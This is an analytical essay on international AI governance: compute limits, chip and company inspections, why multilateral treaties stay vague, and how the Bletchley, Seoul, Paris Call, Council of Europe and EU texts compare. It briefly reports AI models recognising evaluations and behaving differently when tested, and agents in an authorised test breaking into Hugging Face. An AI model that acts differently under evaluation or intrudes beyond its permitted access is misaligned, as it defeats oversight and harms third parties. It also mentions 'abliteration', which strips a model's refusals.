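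Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Many developers do not publish how much computing power they use, and the answer depends on which models and tests a researcher compares. A small model may match an older, larger one on a test partly because it was trained on the larger model's answers, which would make progress look faster than it is for a developer starting from nothing. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about 7-fold by itself. Epoch AI found a wide range for a different measure, the price of running a model, which fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task.

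Governments could lower the limits as efficiency improves. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. Inspectors would soon need to check ordinary offices, and then homes. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked, so they want to restrict research into better training methods. This is the most intrusive part of their plan, but without it the chip limits would soon become ineffective.

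Regulators with other aims want to raise the limit instead of lowering it. Belfield expects a threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time, so that it covers only the few largest models. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure tenfold, to 10²⁶, because developers' training runs keep growing. A rising limit suits a government that wants to watch the leading companies, but a government that wants to stop anyone from gaining a particular ability needs a falling one. States that agree to "a compute threshold" may therefore still disagree about its purpose and whether it should rise or fall.

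Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of a model's ability. A developer can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, or by adapting an existing model, and a limit on new training does not fully cover either method. Inspection would also be less effective if developers became better at spreading training across many sites.

### Testing the models instead

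Inspectors could avoid some of these problems by testing what a model can do. Compute is only a rough guide to the abilities governments worry about, such as hacking. The Norwegian-Finnish Call takes this approach with its thresholds of dangerous capability.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a limit on compute to tests of models as the main trigger. Testers look only for dangers they have thought of, and they can test a model only once it exists, whereas a compute limit applies before training starts. The researchers would still use tests to update the limit, lowering it when a model reached a known standard with less computing power. Combining the methods this way is better than choosing one, though they admit that the tests are not yet precise enough and that the limit would need a wide margin of safety.

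Models can also behave differently during a test. Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. A uranium sample gives the same reading whoever measures it, whereas an AI inspector has to consider whether a model that does well in a test would behave the same way afterwards.

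The Hugging Face break-in showed that testing can be dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests. An inspector who relied on the developer for information would have learned of the attack after Hugging Face did.

Checks on chips would probably not have prevented it either. The agents were running in an evaluation that their developer had authorised, which even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues would generally permit. Preventing such an accident requires checking how well the developer has isolated its systems, which is more like inspecting a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses than accounting for nuclear material.

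Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, propose inspecting whole companies in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They think the United States and China could do this without waiting for new hardware, by giving auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

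Auditors who can read internal messages, question staff and watch experiments would notice much that a meter on a chip cannot measure. They could also check whether a company contains its AI agents properly. But they would also see the company's most valuable secrets. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. The same conflict between transparency and security helped defeat the American plan of 1946.

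Inspecting AI carries a greater risk of theft than inspecting missiles, because an inspector could copy the code and data and take them away. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors see code and data under supervision but forbid them to take any storage device out of the building. This reduces the risk of theft, but an expert could still remember ideas. According to Ansari, Brundage and colleagues also describe audits at the highest level of assurance, with short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deception, but consider them not yet feasible.

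### Which institution suits which method

If dangerous models continue to require large training runs, inspecting data centres is feasible, and two governments could do most of it. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI chip clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. The two could inspect each other under a bilateral treaty, as Washington and Moscow did with missiles. A central agency would become more useful as smaller installations began to matter, because inspectors would need access to many more countries and a common register of chips.

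Chip-making is concentrated in a few places, which favours a club of exporters. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could track new chips without waiting for a treaty among all UN members, and could refuse to supply countries that did not accept inspection. Taiwan would be an awkward member of a UN agency, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The club would lose its influence if other countries caught up in chip manufacturing.

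National regulators are well suited to testing models and checking how developers contain them, provided the law gives regulators access. They can inspect a company without handing its secrets to a rival state, and the network of AI institutes can help them agree on methods. An international body could then audit the regulators, as Trager and colleagues propose. Governments that distrust each other's regulators would still want their own auditors inside the companies, which again suggests a bilateral deal.

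If efficiency improves at close to the highest estimated rates, or developers publish models that are already dangerous, chip inspectors will not keep up for long. The 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers would then have the better case for relying on bodies such as drug regulators, the civil aviation organisation and the telecommunication union, which set rules for using a technology that is already widespread. These bodies could make hospitals, aircraft and networks safer against AI that anyone can run, but could not stop anyone from building it.

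## Why agreements with many members tend to be vague

A chip register or a limit on training works only if its member states agree on details, such as which chips count, how many operations a training run may use and how soon inspectors may enter. Agreements among many states often leave such details out. Cihon and colleagues see this as a drawback of a central AI agency, which they expect would have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Other treaties give more reason for hope, but only if one distinguishes between the several faults that people tend to call vagueness.

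An agreement is imprecise when its text does not make clear who must do what, by when and by what measure. It is shallow when it requires little beyond what its members would have done anyway. It lacks enforcement when a member that breaks it faces little consequence.

A treaty can be shallow, vague or weakly enforced without having the other two faults. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a precise but shallow limit, freezing their land-based missile launchers at the number they already had or were building. The disarmament clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would require a great deal of the nuclear powers if they carried it out, but it sets no date or number. The American-Soviet treaty of 1987 abolished intermediate-range missiles in exact terms, but the main penalty for cheating was that the other side might withdraw, as the United States did in 2019.

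The faults often occur together because a reluctant government can protect itself with any of them. It can ask for looser words, a lower number or no penalty, and may drop one of these demands if it gets another.

### The least willing state

The best-known explanation of shallow agreements is the "law of the least ambitious programme", formulated in 1980 by Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist who studied fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. If an agreement needs the consent of every important party, and each judges it only on its merits, they will adopt only what the least enthusiastic party accepts. No world government can overrule a state that refuses, so the others have to weaken their proposal until that state agrees.

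Underdal acknowledged that arguments, payments or pressure can sometimes change a reluctant state's position. In the 1980s, for example, Britain resisted a European directive on pollution from large power stations. Other governments won over its allies with compensation, and Britain gave in once it was isolated.

Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, examined how widely the law applies, citing a database of environmental agreements. The rules required unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but members decided that way in practice in 79 per cent. Governments evidently avoid voting even where the rules allow it. Underdal himself later restricted the law to "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without. The United States, for example, refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrial countries, but could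 not stop the others from bringing it into force.

The effect of requiring unanimity also depends on what happens if talks fail. If there are no rules yet, each state does as it likes, which suits the states least willing to agree. But if a rule already exists and stays in force until members change it, unanimity protects the rule. In 1990 any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed sanctions on Iraq, and once the sanctions were in place, any of them could stop the Council from lifting them.

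The 2015 agreement with Iran used the same device. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block their return. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

Even the order of votes can affect which rule is adopted. Suppose one group of states wants a strict rule and another wants a mild one, but both prefer either rule to none. If the mild rule is put to a vote first, the strict group can veto it, knowing that the others will then accept the strict one. This tactic does not work against a government that would rather have no rule at all.

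### Why negotiators choose unclear words

Underdal's law explains why duties are weak better than it explains why wording is unclear, since governments could agree on a low limit and state it exactly. One reason they choose vague wording is that governments with opposed aims can sign the same text if each can read it in its own way. States without nuclear weapons can read the disarmament clause as a promise to disarm, and the nuclear powers can read it as a promise to negotiate. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, add that precise duties make it clearer to each government who will gain and who will lose, which gives governments more to disagree about.

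Diplomats who cover many subjects may also be unable to judge a technical limit. If a negotiator does not know whether a limit of 10²⁴ operations would affect one company at home or fifty, they have good reason to ask for "appropriate measures" instead. Small and poor countries have the fewest experts to consult. In nuclear control, governments avoided much of this difficulty by letting the IAEA set the quantities and detection times in its manuals.

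Even well-informed negotiators have a reason to avoid numerical limits when a technology is changing quickly. A compute limit becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient, and a treaty with many members is hard to amend. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a similar problem, the "joint decision trap", in which a single member can keep an outdated rule in place because changing it requires unanimity. Broad principles go out of date more slowly, but they give inspectors little to check.

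### High compliance with modest duties

In the early 1990s, Abram and Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and other scholars found that states generally complied with treaties even though punishment was rare. They attributed most lapses to unclear texts, a lack of means, or social and economic change. They recommended better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding that compliance is high but not the conclusion drawn from it. High compliance may mean only that a treaty asked for little, because governments choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. They give the example of a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because school orchestras in a district that cut them make no more mistakes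 at concerts than those in a district that did not. The orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

They support this with a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. If one cheats, the other raises its tariff again for a while. With the figures they chose, two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

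World trade fits the model well. Under the old trade agreement, a country could block a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once. When members agreed on much more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also made rulings take effect unless every member opposed them. That system has been weaker since 2019, when American vetoes of new judges left the World Trade Organization's appeals body unable to hear cases.

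Without penalties for violations, members may not comply with a demanding agreement. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent heavier than it had announced. Agreements with few members can also be vague. This treaty had only five, yet it restricted fortifications in the Pacific without defining "fortification" or "naval base".

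The missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 count against the argument of Downs and colleagues, because the treaties made deep cuts with little provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have changed less than they seemed to. This is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in their argument, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and a sceptic can nearly always suppose that they would have done the same.

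### A worked example with ten states

Suppose ten states are negotiating one AI safety rule, whose strictness can range from level 1 to level 10. The least willing state accepts at most level 1, the next at most level 2, and so on up to 10. A simple measure of what the agreement achieves is:

*total effect = level of the rule × number of members*

Under consensus, all ten states join at level 1 and the total is 10. If a club chose level 6 instead, only five states would join, but the total would be 30.

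Now suppose the two least willing states each have 40 per cent of the world's frontier AI development and the other eight have 2.5 per cent each. The last column of the table shows the level multiplied by the members' percentage share of development instead of by the number of members.

| Level | Members | Total, counting states equally | Members' share of development | Total, weighted by share |
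|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 60% | 120 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 20% | 60 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 12.5% | 75 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.5% | 25 |

The club at level 6 now achieves less than the weak consensus, because its members do only an eighth of the development. Level 2 is best, since only one of the two large states leaves. At level 3 the other large state leaves too, and the total falls by half. Whether a club does better than a broad agreement therefore depends on which states stay outside.

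The example leaves out several things that could change the result. Developers might move to countries outside the club, which would make the club less effective. But it might also attract members later, or the reluctant states might accept a stricter rule once they saw that it bound their rivals too.

Economic models of environmental treaties differ on whether an agreement can be both broad and effective. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, notes that the standard models predict small coalitions that achieve little, although broader and more successful treaties exist. In *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition can start small and grow large, but broad agreements are shallow and short-lived, while narrow ones are deep and long-lived. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) finds that a treaty that includes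 every country can be efficient if governments care enough about the future.

### The same rule for everyone, or different duties

The ten states in the example all had to follow the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the conflict between wide membership and deep commitments comes from assuming a single rule for all members. If two countries agree to cut their pollution of a shared sea sharply, they can keep those cuts when a less willing neighbour joins. The neighbour can accept a looser limit that is still below its present level of pollution, and all three benefit.

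If each state in the ten-state example accepted its own maximum, the total would be 55 with states counted equally and 250 with states weighted by share. Both totals are higher than any single level achieves.

In Gilligan's example, four states each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth emits two, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. If the fifth joins, the total falls to about 2.2, although the fifth cuts its own pollution by only a third. Its cut makes the treaty more valuable to the others, so the state that drafts the proposal can ask them for larger cuts.

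Gilligan concedes an important limitation of his model, which is that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it. The fifth state therefore cannot stay outside and benefit from the others' restraint. By Gilligan's figures it would prefer to do so, and real governments often can.

He finds some support in history. The 23 founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade invited a wide range of other states in 1947 and did not exclude protectionist ones such as India. By contrast, when European governments planned a common currency, they discussed letting a "hard core" of countries go ahead, because members of a currency union have to share one monetary policy.

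States could take on different duties to fund AI regulators or test models. But a halt to the development of superintelligence would need nearly the same limit everywhere, because a developer in the country with the loosest limit could build what other countries had forbidden.

Tailored duties also take more negotiation. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, note that a single text offers every state the same terms, however heavy the burden on each, while separate bilateral deals can fit each state but take more work to negotiate. Covering every pair among ten states would take 45 deals, and among the UN's 193 members 18,528. The conflict between wide membership and deep commitments may ease after a first agreement. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, find that large groups with diverse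 preferences avoid deep commitments in their first trade agreements, but expect no such effect in later ones.

### What deters states from joining

Bernauer and colleagues tested which features of a treaty attract or deter members, using 211 environmental treaties and protocols that every country could join. They recorded which of these features each treaty's text contained and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006. They controlled for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

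| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantitative targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| Aid for any member | +79% | Yes |
| Aid for developing countries | +648% | Yes |

Exact targets deterred states from joining, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement did not. This doesn't show that states would accept an AI inspectorate, because Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that many of these provisions may exist only on paper, and a government has little reason to fear an enforcement clause that nobody expects to use. The study also covers only completed treaties, so it misses any that failed because some states refused inspection.

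By the study's estimate, treaties that offer aid to developing countries get about seven and a half times as many ratifications as treaties that don't. Part of this difference may reflect the kind of treaty, since negotiators are most likely to offer such aid when they want every country to join. The effect of exact targets is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, found a small effect that was not statistically significant.

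States can also ratify an agreement without changing their behaviour. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade, distinguishes what members have agreed to do from how far they cooperate. Still, the results of Bernauer and colleagues suggest that not every demanding feature deters states from joining. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had targets, monitoring, enforcement and aid for developing countries. Their model predicts 145 ratifications for a treaty with these features, and the protocol had 164.

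### The ozone treaties and the Paris Agreement

The ozone treaties began with general promises and became specific later. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer and cooperate on research, but set no targets for cutting the chemicals that damage it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries ten years longer. When the protocol took effect in 1989, only 29 states and the European Community had joined, but they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption.

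Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its rules quickly. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough to bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already listed in the annexes, provided that majorities of both developing and industrial countries agree. The change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Members used this procedure to turn the planned halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out, and richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. Every UN member state has since joined the protocol.

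Adding a new group of chemicals is slower because it requires an amendment that governments must ratify. That partly explains the long delay over hydrofluorocarbons.

Economists cited by Downs and colleagues doubted in 1994 that the Montreal Protocol had achieved much, because producers had been willing to make the first cuts anyway. That criticism is fair for the 1987 targets but weaker for the phase-out that followed. The negotiators had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Industry developed substitutes for CFCs, but nobody sells a harmless substitute for a frontier AI model. Few companies made CFCs, and members could restrict trade in them with countries that had not joined.

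Climate negotiators started in the same way, with a framework convention in 1992 and a protocol with exact targets at Kyoto in 1997. The targets applied only to industrial countries, and the United States, the largest of them, stayed out. In 2015 the negotiators of the Paris Agreement put American membership first. To avoid a vote in the US Senate, they settled on "pledge and review", in which each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress. Almost every country joined. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but the weaker duties still apply to the other members.

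As in Gilligan's solution, members of the Paris Agreement have different targets. But in his model, states bargain over each other's limits and punish those that cheat. The Paris Agreement is fairly precise about procedure, since governments must submit a new pledge every five years, but shallow on emissions, since each government decides how much to promise.

### Design features that produce detailed rules

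The ozone treaties suggest that a large membership can agree on exact rules if the main treaty contains the principles and an annex contains the numbers. Members then need a way to change the annex without unanimity. Parties to the convention on trade in endangered species can vote by a two-thirds majority to add a species to the list of those banned from trade. The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits.

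Agreements that allow majority voting often also let a state opt out of decisions it dislikes. Norway objected to the International Whaling Commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. An AI agency could survive if a country with no frontier developers opted out of a limit on training, but the limit would lose most of its effect if a leading country opted out.

Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry dates to keep rules current. But if a rule lapses unless everyone renews it, the least willing state regains its veto at every renewal. An agency could avoid this by setting regular review dates and leaving the old rule in force until members vote to replace it. An old AI rule might be badly out of date by then, but inspectors would still have a rule to apply.

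Negotiators can also divide a large agreement into parts. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to cover autonomous weapons in separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that a major power could accept some and refuse others. This makes it easier to agree on detailed rules for the parts everyone accepts, but the major powers may refuse the part that matters most.

The founders of an agreement can guard against that by deciding who must join before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once it had at least eleven members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Founders of an AI agreement could set a similar condition based on shares of computing power or frontier development. In the ten-state example, a threshold of 60 per cent would allow the agreement at level 2 to take effect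 but not the club at level 6.

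## What international texts on AI require of their signatories

Among six international AI texts adopted between November 2023 and November 2026, those with the fewest signatories are not the most precise. This suggests that wide membership is not the main cause of vague agreements.

Governments agreed three of these texts among themselves: the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI summit, the UN's Global Digital Compact, and the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

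| Text | Signatories | Binding? | Numerical threshold | Deadline | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | No | None | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | No | Each company sets its own | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Mostly the companies | Nothing |
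| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | All 193 UN members | No | None for AI | Review in 2027 | General Assembly | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention, opened for signature September 2024 | 13 by February 2025, including the EU | Yes, on parties once in force | None | First report within two years of joining | National oversight bodies and a conference of parties | Talks between the parties |
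| EU code of practice, July 2025 | About 26 companies by August 2025, and xAI for one chapter | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | 10²⁵ training operations, set by the AI Act | Several, some of only a few days | European Commission | Fines under the AI Act |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies at the start | No | None | None | National authorities and outside evaluators, with exceptions | Nothing |

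### Bletchley, Seoul and the UN compact

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, and that their agenda would include "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". "Respective" means that each government chooses its own policy, and the same sentence allows for differences in national circumstances and law. The declaration required no immediate change from its signatories except that they continue talking.

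The Global Digital Compact has almost seven times as many signatories and one much clearer promise. UN members undertook to "initiate, within the United Nations, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance" and to create a scientific panel. Anyone can check whether they have done so, and they have. A very broad group can evidently make precise commitments about its own meetings. But these commitments required work only from diplomats in New York. They did not require any developer to change its conduct or any government to regulate developers.

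At Seoul the companies went further, each promising to decide at what point a model's severe risks became intolerable and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point. They also had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, nine months later.

By March 2025, the evaluator METR had counted 12 companies with such frameworks, out of the 20 that had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise at first required less change from them than from companies that had never written down when they would stop. But each company sets its own limit, decides whether a model has reached it, and can revise it later.

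### Who signed the Paris Call

Published lists of the Call's signatories differ. According to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office named six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four research and civil-society groups. The Government.nl page lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

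Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said after the meeting that Japan had not signed, Sada El-Balad reports. The nine states on the Dutch page are the host and the eight countries whose leaders took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so whoever compiled the Dutch list may have counted attendance as a signature.

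That makes the British and Sierra Leonean entries doubtful too. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham's part in the meeting and his plans to raise AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but mentions no British signature. Six states is the safest count for 9 November. The Call stayed open to others, and President Macron's later figure of 18 supporting heads of state and government suggests that the list has grown, though some of those leaders may not have signed.

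All of the original six except France had also signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call for Control. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google and Meta did not sign, although both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

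Japan stayed out of the non-binding text, although Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that loss of control over frontier AI was a security problem that crossed borders. Kihara then explained Japan's decision by saying that governments should not settle on a particular approach yet, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

### What the Paris Call asks for

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They want shared technical standards and think the network of national AI institutes could help make results comparable. Nobody has been assigned to write the framework, and it has no deadline.

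They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could be useful because developers now describe their tests in different ways, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare models from different companies. But a company can call an embarrassing result sensitive to avoid publishing it, and the signatories did not agree on who would settle disputes over what counts as sensitive.

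The most concrete duty falls on developers, who must "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control" during training and internal use as well as after release. Covering models before release matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test. A developer that signed ought to have checked by the next day whether it could stop every model it was training or testing.

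The check would probably be short for most large developers, since a company that runs its own models can already turn off the machines. A switch is also of little use if the company notices the problem too late. The duty applies only to copies the developer controls, so it does not cover those that other people have downloaded.

Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Hugging Face, publish models or host them for others to download. In the Call, developers acknowledge that users can remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration" (altering the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests). They agree that this risk needs attention and that open models have benefits worth preserving, but they do not promise to withhold any model because of the risk.

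The signatories want common categories for incidents and faster warnings among companies and governments, but they committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No one has to report specific kinds of incident to a designated office by a deadline. Governments made one practical promise, to offer confidential channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A government without such a channel would have to set one up, but has no deadline.

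ABC Color's summary of the French presidency's communiqué makes some of these duties sound firmer than they are. In the summary, developers commit to making evaluation by independent experts easier, and policymakers commit to clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage. In the Call itself, developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and policymakers merely recognise that laws should clarify liability.

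In one stricter-looking sentence, the signatories commit to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This repeats a duty that companies already have in the European Union, and it requires nothing yet in countries whose governments have set no standards for frontier models.

### The critics of the Paris Call

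The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories have no common limits on risk. Libnanews reports that the presidency's communiqué specified no timetable or sanctions; the declaration itself contains neither. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

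Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the statement describes what is needed but will not work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards have not worked before. This is a better criticism than pointing only to the absence of fines, because a regulator with staff could at least ask in six months whether the repository exists.

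The Call's lack of risk limits is easier to excuse than its lack of a timetable. Governments have not agreed anywhere on, for instance, how much help with a biological weapon makes a model too dangerous to release, and an afternoon meeting of about fifty people was unlikely to set that threshold. The signatories needed no new science, however, to name a date for opening a repository.

France had sought something more definite in the G7. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she had used ministerial meetings in September and October to seek a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The other six members were ready to issue a joint statement, but the United States asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico Europe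 report. France published a summary in its own name that referred only to considering such a group.

A White House official gave a different reason, saying the proposal was vaguely defined and risked unnecessary bureaucracy. In either case, one refusal was enough to stop a joint statement by seven governments, as expected under Underdal's law.

That cannot explain the Paris Call, however, because the United States did not have to sign it. The host could have offered a stricter text to whoever would accept it. One likely reason it did not is that the Call had to suit companies with opposed interests, some of which publish their models while others keep them private. Macron may also have preferred many prominent signatories to a precise text, since a declaration that OpenAI and Anthropic had refused to sign would have attracted much less attention.

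### How negotiators loosened the Council of Europe's convention

Governments worked on the Council of Europe's convention for much longer. A preparatory committee began work in 2019, and negotiations on the text ended in March 2024. All 46 member states took part, as did the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

The biggest change concerned private companies, which early drafts treated the same as governments. The news site Euractiv reported at the time that the United States wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies unless a country chose to include companies, and that Britain, Canada and Japan supported this position. The European Commission wanted to include companies from the start.

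The final text is a compromise. Parties must apply the convention's principles to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address" the risks, but it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. A government that wants to do little about its AI industry can describe what it already does as appropriate measures.

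National security was also contentious. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. National defence is outside its scope. The national security exemption had support well beyond the United States, as EU governments had insisted on a similar one in the EU AI Act.

The provision on bans also became milder. In 2021 the preparatory committee suggested that the treaty allow for full or partial bans on uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk. Under the final wording, "each Party shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" where it considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can fulfil this duty by assessing the need for a ban and deciding that none is necessary.

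Before the last round of talks, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that such general and declaratory provisions would lead countries to apply the convention differently. Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the American delegation had also asked for drafting to be limited to prospective parties. That excluded civil-society groups from the meetings where governments negotiated these changes, though the groups still campaigned against the exemptions.

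A state has almost no immediate obligations after signing the treaty. Once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force, the state must "adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights, so existing laws may be enough. It must also name an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years. Parties are to settle disagreements about the treaty by negotiation or other peaceful means.

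The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. Japan and Canada signed in February 2025, bringing the number of signatories to 13, including the United States and the European Union, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Signs 1st Int'l Treaty on AI*. None had ratified it at that point.

The concessions helped win an American signature in September 2024, under President Biden. The present administration opposes global governance of AI, so it has little reason to ratify. Negotiators may therefore have weakened the duties on companies in every other country to accommodate a state that never becomes a party. Underdal's law fits this case closely, although the most influential reluctant state was only an observer at the Council of Europe.

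### The European code of practice

The EU's code is much more exact. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to "adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", which on its own sounds no firmer than Bletchley. But the chapter then runs to about forty pages of measures. Among other things, a company with a model above the AI Act's threshold must:

- finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model has reached the threshold;
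- give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days;
- assess four named risks, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
- send the Office a report on the model before placing it on the market;
- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find any who are qualified.

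A signatory company with a frontier model must report incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm. It has two days from learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

At least six of the ten companies behind the Paris Call had signed the code more than a year earlier: Anthropic, Cohere, Domyn, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Call's general language on evaluation and incidents adds little in Europe to what these companies had already accepted, but it could matter more elsewhere.

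The code has the same gap that critics see in the Paris Call. Each company defines its own risk tiers and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission can object, but it has no common figure for deciding when a model is too dangerous. The code is much more precise about documents, dates and tests than about when a developer has to stop. Its five-day limit would not necessarily have sped up the response to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI took days to connect the intrusion with its own agents.

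Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Many of the smaller signatories build no models large enough for that chapter to apply. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does, which may be more work. The Seoul commitments are voluntary in a different sense, because a company that doesn't join them has no obligation to show anyone that it meets them.

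Several features of the European process allowed the code to be detailed. Independent experts wrote it after inviting comments from about a thousand participants, so the companies could lobby but had no veto. The AI Act had already settled what the code had to cover. If the experts had failed to produce an adequate text by August 2025, the Commission could have issued common rules itself, so the companies could not count on avoiding rules if the code failed.

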